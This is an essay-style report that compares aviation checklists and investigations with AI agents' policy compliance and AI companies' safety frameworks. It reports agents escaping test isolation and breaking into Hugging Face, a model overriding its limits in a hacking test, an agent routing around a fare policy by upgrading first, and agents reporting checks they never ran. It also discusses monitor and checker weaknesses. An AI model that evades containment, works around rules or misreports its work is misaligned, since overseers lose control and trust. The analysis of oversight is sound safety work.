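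The model was right that the targets in the recreated tests were simulated, but this is a weaker defence of its behaviour because it did not reach that conclusion from good evidence. It had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning contains references to a simulation.

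This was a hacking test with some of the model's usual safeguards switched off, so it cannot show how often a customer service agent would override a refund policy. But it suggests that asking a model about a rule is a poor test of whether it will follow the rule. The Bedford pilots completed simulator courses in a month when they were skipping control checks at work. Similarly, an agent could pass a company's quiz on its refund policy and still break the policy on the job.

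### Lapses and violations without a person

Some agent failures look like human lapses. An agent may ask for the customer's agreement 19 times and fail to ask the twentieth time, although the policy and the request are the same. The causes must be different, because an agent doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift or lose its place when a controller calls. A reminder just before the relevant step might help, but rest would not.

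The word "violation" fits less well. A technician who takes a shortcut can usually say why, but when a model states a rule and then breaks it, the reasons it gives may be invalid, as they were in the July incident, and may not be what caused the action. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may teach a model to put finishing above following the rules. This resembles the pressure on a mechanic to meet a departure time, except that the pressure came during training.

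An agent also has no licence to lose and does not fly in the aircraft it helps to maintain. The absence of these incentives may matter less than one would expect, since the business jet crews had both and still left out the check. A more serious problem is that copies of one model lack the variety found in a group of people. If a line in a repair manual is ambiguous, some mechanics will misread it and others won't, and sooner or later they will argue about it. A thousand copies of one model will tend to misread the line in the same way, and people may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

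Being identical also has advantages. A developer can correct a fault in every copy at once, which no airline can do with its pilots. Drift should also be less of a problem, because a model that stays fixed after training does not learn from shortcuts that caused no trouble. An agent that stores memories could still learn this way, and training the next model on old logs may teach it the shortcuts they contain.

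### Blocking the step

The most direct remedy is an interlock, software that blocks an agent's tool call until the action's precondition is met. For example, the refund tool could reject any request unless the booking record shows a refundable fare. An interlock works equally well whether the agent overlooked the rule or overrode it.

In *AgentSpec* (2025), Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun describe a way to write such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as stopping the action. In their experiments, the rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code. This protection depends on someone having foreseen the danger and written a rule for it.

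A barrier can work as designed and still fail to enforce a policy, as a case from tau2-bench shows. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, so the correct response to one customer was to refuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model had instead proposed upgrading the cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changing the flights, since the ticket would no longer be basic economy. Software that blocked flight changes on basic economy tickets would have allowed both steps. *PolicyGuide* argues for guiding the agent through the whole workflow instead of guarding one action at a time, which is the right response to this kind of gap.

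Some rules are also hard to turn into software. A program can read a fare class from a database, but it cannot easily check whether a customer's account of a family emergency is true, or whether the customer understood the price before saying yes.

### A second model as checker

A second AI model can check the agent's past or planned actions against the policy. This model is closer to a monitoring pilot than to an interlock, because it can apply rules that need interpretation but can also be wrong.

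A checker is less useful if it shares the agent's faults. Suppose an agent breaks the policy in 4 per cent of tasks and a checker misses one breach in ten. If their errors are independent, 0.4 per cent of tasks contain a breach that the checker misses. Now suppose half the breaches come from misreading an ambiguous line, and the checker misreads it too. It misses all of those breaches and a tenth of the rest, so 2.2 per cent of tasks contain a missed breach. That is more than five times as many, though the checker would seem just as good when tested on other mistakes. A model from a different developer is less likely to share the agent's faults, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

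Automated compliance checks can contain errors, so they also need to be verified. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tests a method for auditing agents' logs against written policies, using 300 old tau-bench runs as part of its evidence. A program labeled which runs broke which rules. When the researchers independently rebuilt every rule from the policy text, they found that the program had matched actions to results by an identification number that most of the logs reused, so it had paired some completed actions with unrelated results. Rerunning the program would not have exposed the error because it would have produced the same wrong labels.

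Auditing logs afterwards is enough when the company can reverse an agent's mistake, as it usually can with a refund. If the agent can delete records or send messages to outsiders, a checker has to see the action before it happens, which slows every task.

### Training against checklists

Developers can also try to make the model itself more compliant. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues turned each instruction into a list of separate requirements. For a request for a short formal letter in French, the requirements might be that the answer is in French, that it is formal and that it is short. An AI judge scored each answer on every item, with help from small programs for items that code could test exactly. The researchers combined the scores and trained the model to prefer the better answers.

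The usual method trains a "reward model" to give each answer one overall score. That score can hide a missing item, since a fluent, helpful answer in English may still score well when the request was for another language. The checklist method improved a model with about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on all five tests the researchers used. None of the methods they compared it with did so. The gains were modest, at four points on one test of following instructions and six on another.

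These were mostly tests of single written answers, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has to check a fare before cancelling a ticket. The method could extend to agents if the judge scored the whole log. Scoring only the final message would be risky, because a model could then get credit for writing that it had checked the fare even if it hadn't. Training on those scores might reduce the number of steps that appear to be skipped while increasing the number of checks that the agent reports but never does.

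### Microsoft's draft code and OpenAI's Model Spec

A company can't write a rule for every situation, so it has to decide what an agent should do when the rules block the task or don't cover it. Two documents from the autumn of 2026 differ in emphasis on this question, much as the two views of safety rules for people do.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September and intends it to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that the code's guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", and that the company linked its timing partly to recent hacking campaigns that used AI agents. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks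 human control above finishing a task. A model must fail the task if the only alternative is to work around a rule.

The case for making an agent treat its limits as final is strong where it can do damage quickly. People can see a failed task and decide what to do about it, but they may not notice a successful workaround, and the agent that devised it may not know why the rule exists. Mythos 5 had a task to finish and produced bad reasons for going beyond its limits. A model that reliably treated those limits as final would have failed the test but left the software project alone.

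OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec still has a strict order of authority, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

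The argument for judgement is that instructions fail most often in cases their writers did not foresee, and a capable model could be most useful in those cases. But the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user seems about to make a mistake, the model should say so and leave the choice to the user. In the detailed critique *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, considers many of the new examples too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

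The two documents are more alike than they first appear. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. It also tells them to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation, which is where Mythos 5 went wrong. Mowshowitz reasonably asks why this last rule covers only side effects.

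The two documents could still lead to different behaviour with the basic economy ticket. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent should refuse if upgrading first counts as working around the policy. Under the Spec, it should consider what the airline meant. The airline may be happy to sell an upgrade, or may have left a gap in its policy by accident. The text doesn't show which is true, so the agent would do best to ask the airline, which either document allows.

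Neither document is evidence of how models behave. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Microsoft's rule seems the safer default for most company procedures, but how much harm it causes depends on how soon someone responds when the agent stops. The two American nuclear plants could demand word-for-word compliance because someone with the authority to change a faulty step was usually close by. If an agent's failed tasks go into a queue that nobody reads for a week, customers will suffer, and managers will be tempted to loosen the rules so the agent can finish more tasks.

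## Safety procedures at AI companies

An AI company's safety framework is a procedure for its staff that sets out how to test its most capable models, which results call for extra safeguards, and who decides whether work can continue. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities by level. OpenAI may not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

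| Question | Airline procedures | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The aircraft's manufacturer, then the airline | The company |
| Who approves changes? | The FAA | The company |
| Who verifies the steps? | The second pilot, with flight data as a later check | Company reviewers and monitoring software, with some outside evaluators |
| What does it record? | Control positions, speeds and cockpit conversation | The models' activity |
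| Who investigates a serious failure? | The NTSB, by right | The company, and outsiders it invites |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring.

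An airline that wants to change a checklist has to satisfy an outside inspector. This forces the airline to explain the change to someone who is not responsible for keeping its flights on schedule. It doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the loss of Northwest's second flap check showed.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under Californian and EU law. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI admits that its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. The company formally reviews the framework at least once every 12 months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also update the framework if a model's abilities change materially.

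### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed summary.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on a model to behave as intended. The risk rises sharply when staff start using the model, because it can then reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. For public release, OpenAI adds more evaluations and, for the most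 capable models, tests by outsiders.

OpenAI tightened these requirements after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, its agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. The agents wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used the service as a message board and a route to the internet.

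OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, so the framework's rule about safeguards during development did not yet apply in July. OpenAI could have followed that rule perfectly and still had the break-in. Similarly, the written procedures at Clairton did not cover the most dangerous part of the workers' job.

A smaller escape followed on 20 September. An agent working on a training task exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. In cockpit terms, monitoring worked well, but trapping, or containing the error once it was noticed, was slow. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added two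 independent barriers.

OpenAI's new central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If the control fails, the model's output stops, a protection that the MD-82's take-off warning lacked. The company also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the isolated environment, whereas nobody tested the Gulfstream's throttle interlock before the FAA approved it.

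### Written safety cases

OpenAI wants to develop safety cases to settle whether a training run should start, which a stop control does not do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. It has to show that the safety steps are enough, while a checklist shows only whether someone did each one.

For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot do harm outside its test environment. Supporting claims, each backed by test results, would cover the network barriers, the monitoring and the stop control. A reviewer could challenge any of these claims. If monitoring takes two and a half hours to trigger a shutdown, the company has to show that the barriers will hold for that long.

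OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

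### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* already takes much of this form. Its section on misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) rests on eight numbered claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

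METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

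This is rather weak support. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities no longer holds once those abilities improve, and safety then depends on the safeguards, which METR doubted were sufficient.

The review was also fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

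METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, involved better access but more secrecy. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusions and few of the grounds for them. By contrast, the NTSB normally puts the factual evidence from a major investigation in a public docket.

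Outside review has produced disagreement. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The practice is also new. Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as a trial in October 2025. It included one review by colleagues at Anthropic and another by METR.

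### Missed steps and rewritten rules

The best-documented lapse at Anthropic occurred in its own tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. Trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment before each run would probably have revealed the connection.

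Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material requested by METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then told everyone affected and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found no other case as serious.

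Anthropic's August report disclosed other lapses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists one instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and another in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these, since few outsiders could have discovered them.

Companies have also changed their safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. He may be right about the effect of a pause, but outsiders can take little assurance from a commitment that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep.

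The August report also lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, the area in which METR thinks the July models may have reached the warning level. This does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid reaching it, but a revised threshold can make progress hard to judge, as it did at Air Canada, where the compliance rate improved partly because the airline had lowered the height at which pilots had to go around.

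OpenAI revised its safety rules after its models had outgrown them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 the company considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. These were serious steps, but OpenAI took them after the Hugging Face break-in.

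### Reports, audits and investigations

US states have begun to require some outside checks. California requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

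Auditors can miss problems in work they don't observe. The outside auditors in the Bedford case approved the operator's safety management system without watching a flight during their second audit. Auditors in Illinois could make the same mistake if they read a company's framework but never examine how staff set up a test.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The July break-in happened during testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so it is doubtful how far these powers cover such cases.

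A US aircraft operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and recorders. The NTSB is separate from the FAA and cannot fine anyone, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These arrangements make it easier to find out what happened before deciding whom to punish. The new AI laws set deadlines for reports, but deadlines do not by themselves create a body to investigate what is reported.

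In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. More recently, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed a system that would combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports of AI incidents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discussed the Hugging Face break-in, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. Painter is the president of METR, now one of the closest things the industry has to an accident investigator. OpenAI brought in METR after the break-in, and METR published its own findings, but it still depends on companies for access.

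### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also relies on its staff to raise problems. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. Airline staff, by contrast, can send a confidential report to NASA, which has no stake in the airline's reputation.

A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to protect people who speak up. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

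The researchers rejected this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees, including the Safety Advisory Group, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

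The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and even aviation's reporting programmes do not excuse every deliberate breach. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three dismissed employees shared, so remaining staff cannot easily tell what they are allowed to share. If they tell evaluators less as a result, the evaluators' reports will get worse, even if every dismissal was justified.

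California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to act. A private evaluator such as METR is not among those recipients. It would help if employees could send technical details to an outside body without first having to decide for themselves what was too sensitive to share.

The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. It began doing so in November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Clear rules for conversations with employees could prevent another case like Korbak's if the rules let staff discuss bad news.

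### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Will Hunt examined whether competition would make aviation companies cut corners on AI safety in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report for the University of California, Berkeley. He found little sign of this. The industry was adopting AI slowly and cautiously in its most safety-critical work. Six years later, aviation regulators are still writing their rules for AI, while AI companies replace their leading models within months.

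Airlines can refine a checklist because crews repeat nearly the same task on millions of flights. The same repetition let the NBAA measure control checks across so many flights. AI companies also have enormous numbers of records, but these cover very different tasks, so the incident rate depends on which records are counted. Four incidents in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. Its first search covered only cyber tests where it thought a model could have reached the internet, and the rate there was three in 141,000, or one in 47,000, which is about 2,500 times as high. Even the higher figure is a poor guide to the next model, which may be better at finding and using an open connection.

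Reviews also go out of date quickly. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a finding about that type usually remains useful long after the investigation ends.

The comparison with aviation checklists works much better for the routine parts of AI development than for release decisions. Before every test, someone has to confirm that the environment is cut off from the internet, that monitoring is running and that the stop control works. These steps change little from one model to the next. Two people could do them by challenge and response. To confirm that the internet is cut off, the second person would try to open a website instead of reading out the setting. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release is more like certifying a new type of aircraft than flying a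 familiar one, and AI companies still make most of that decision themselves.
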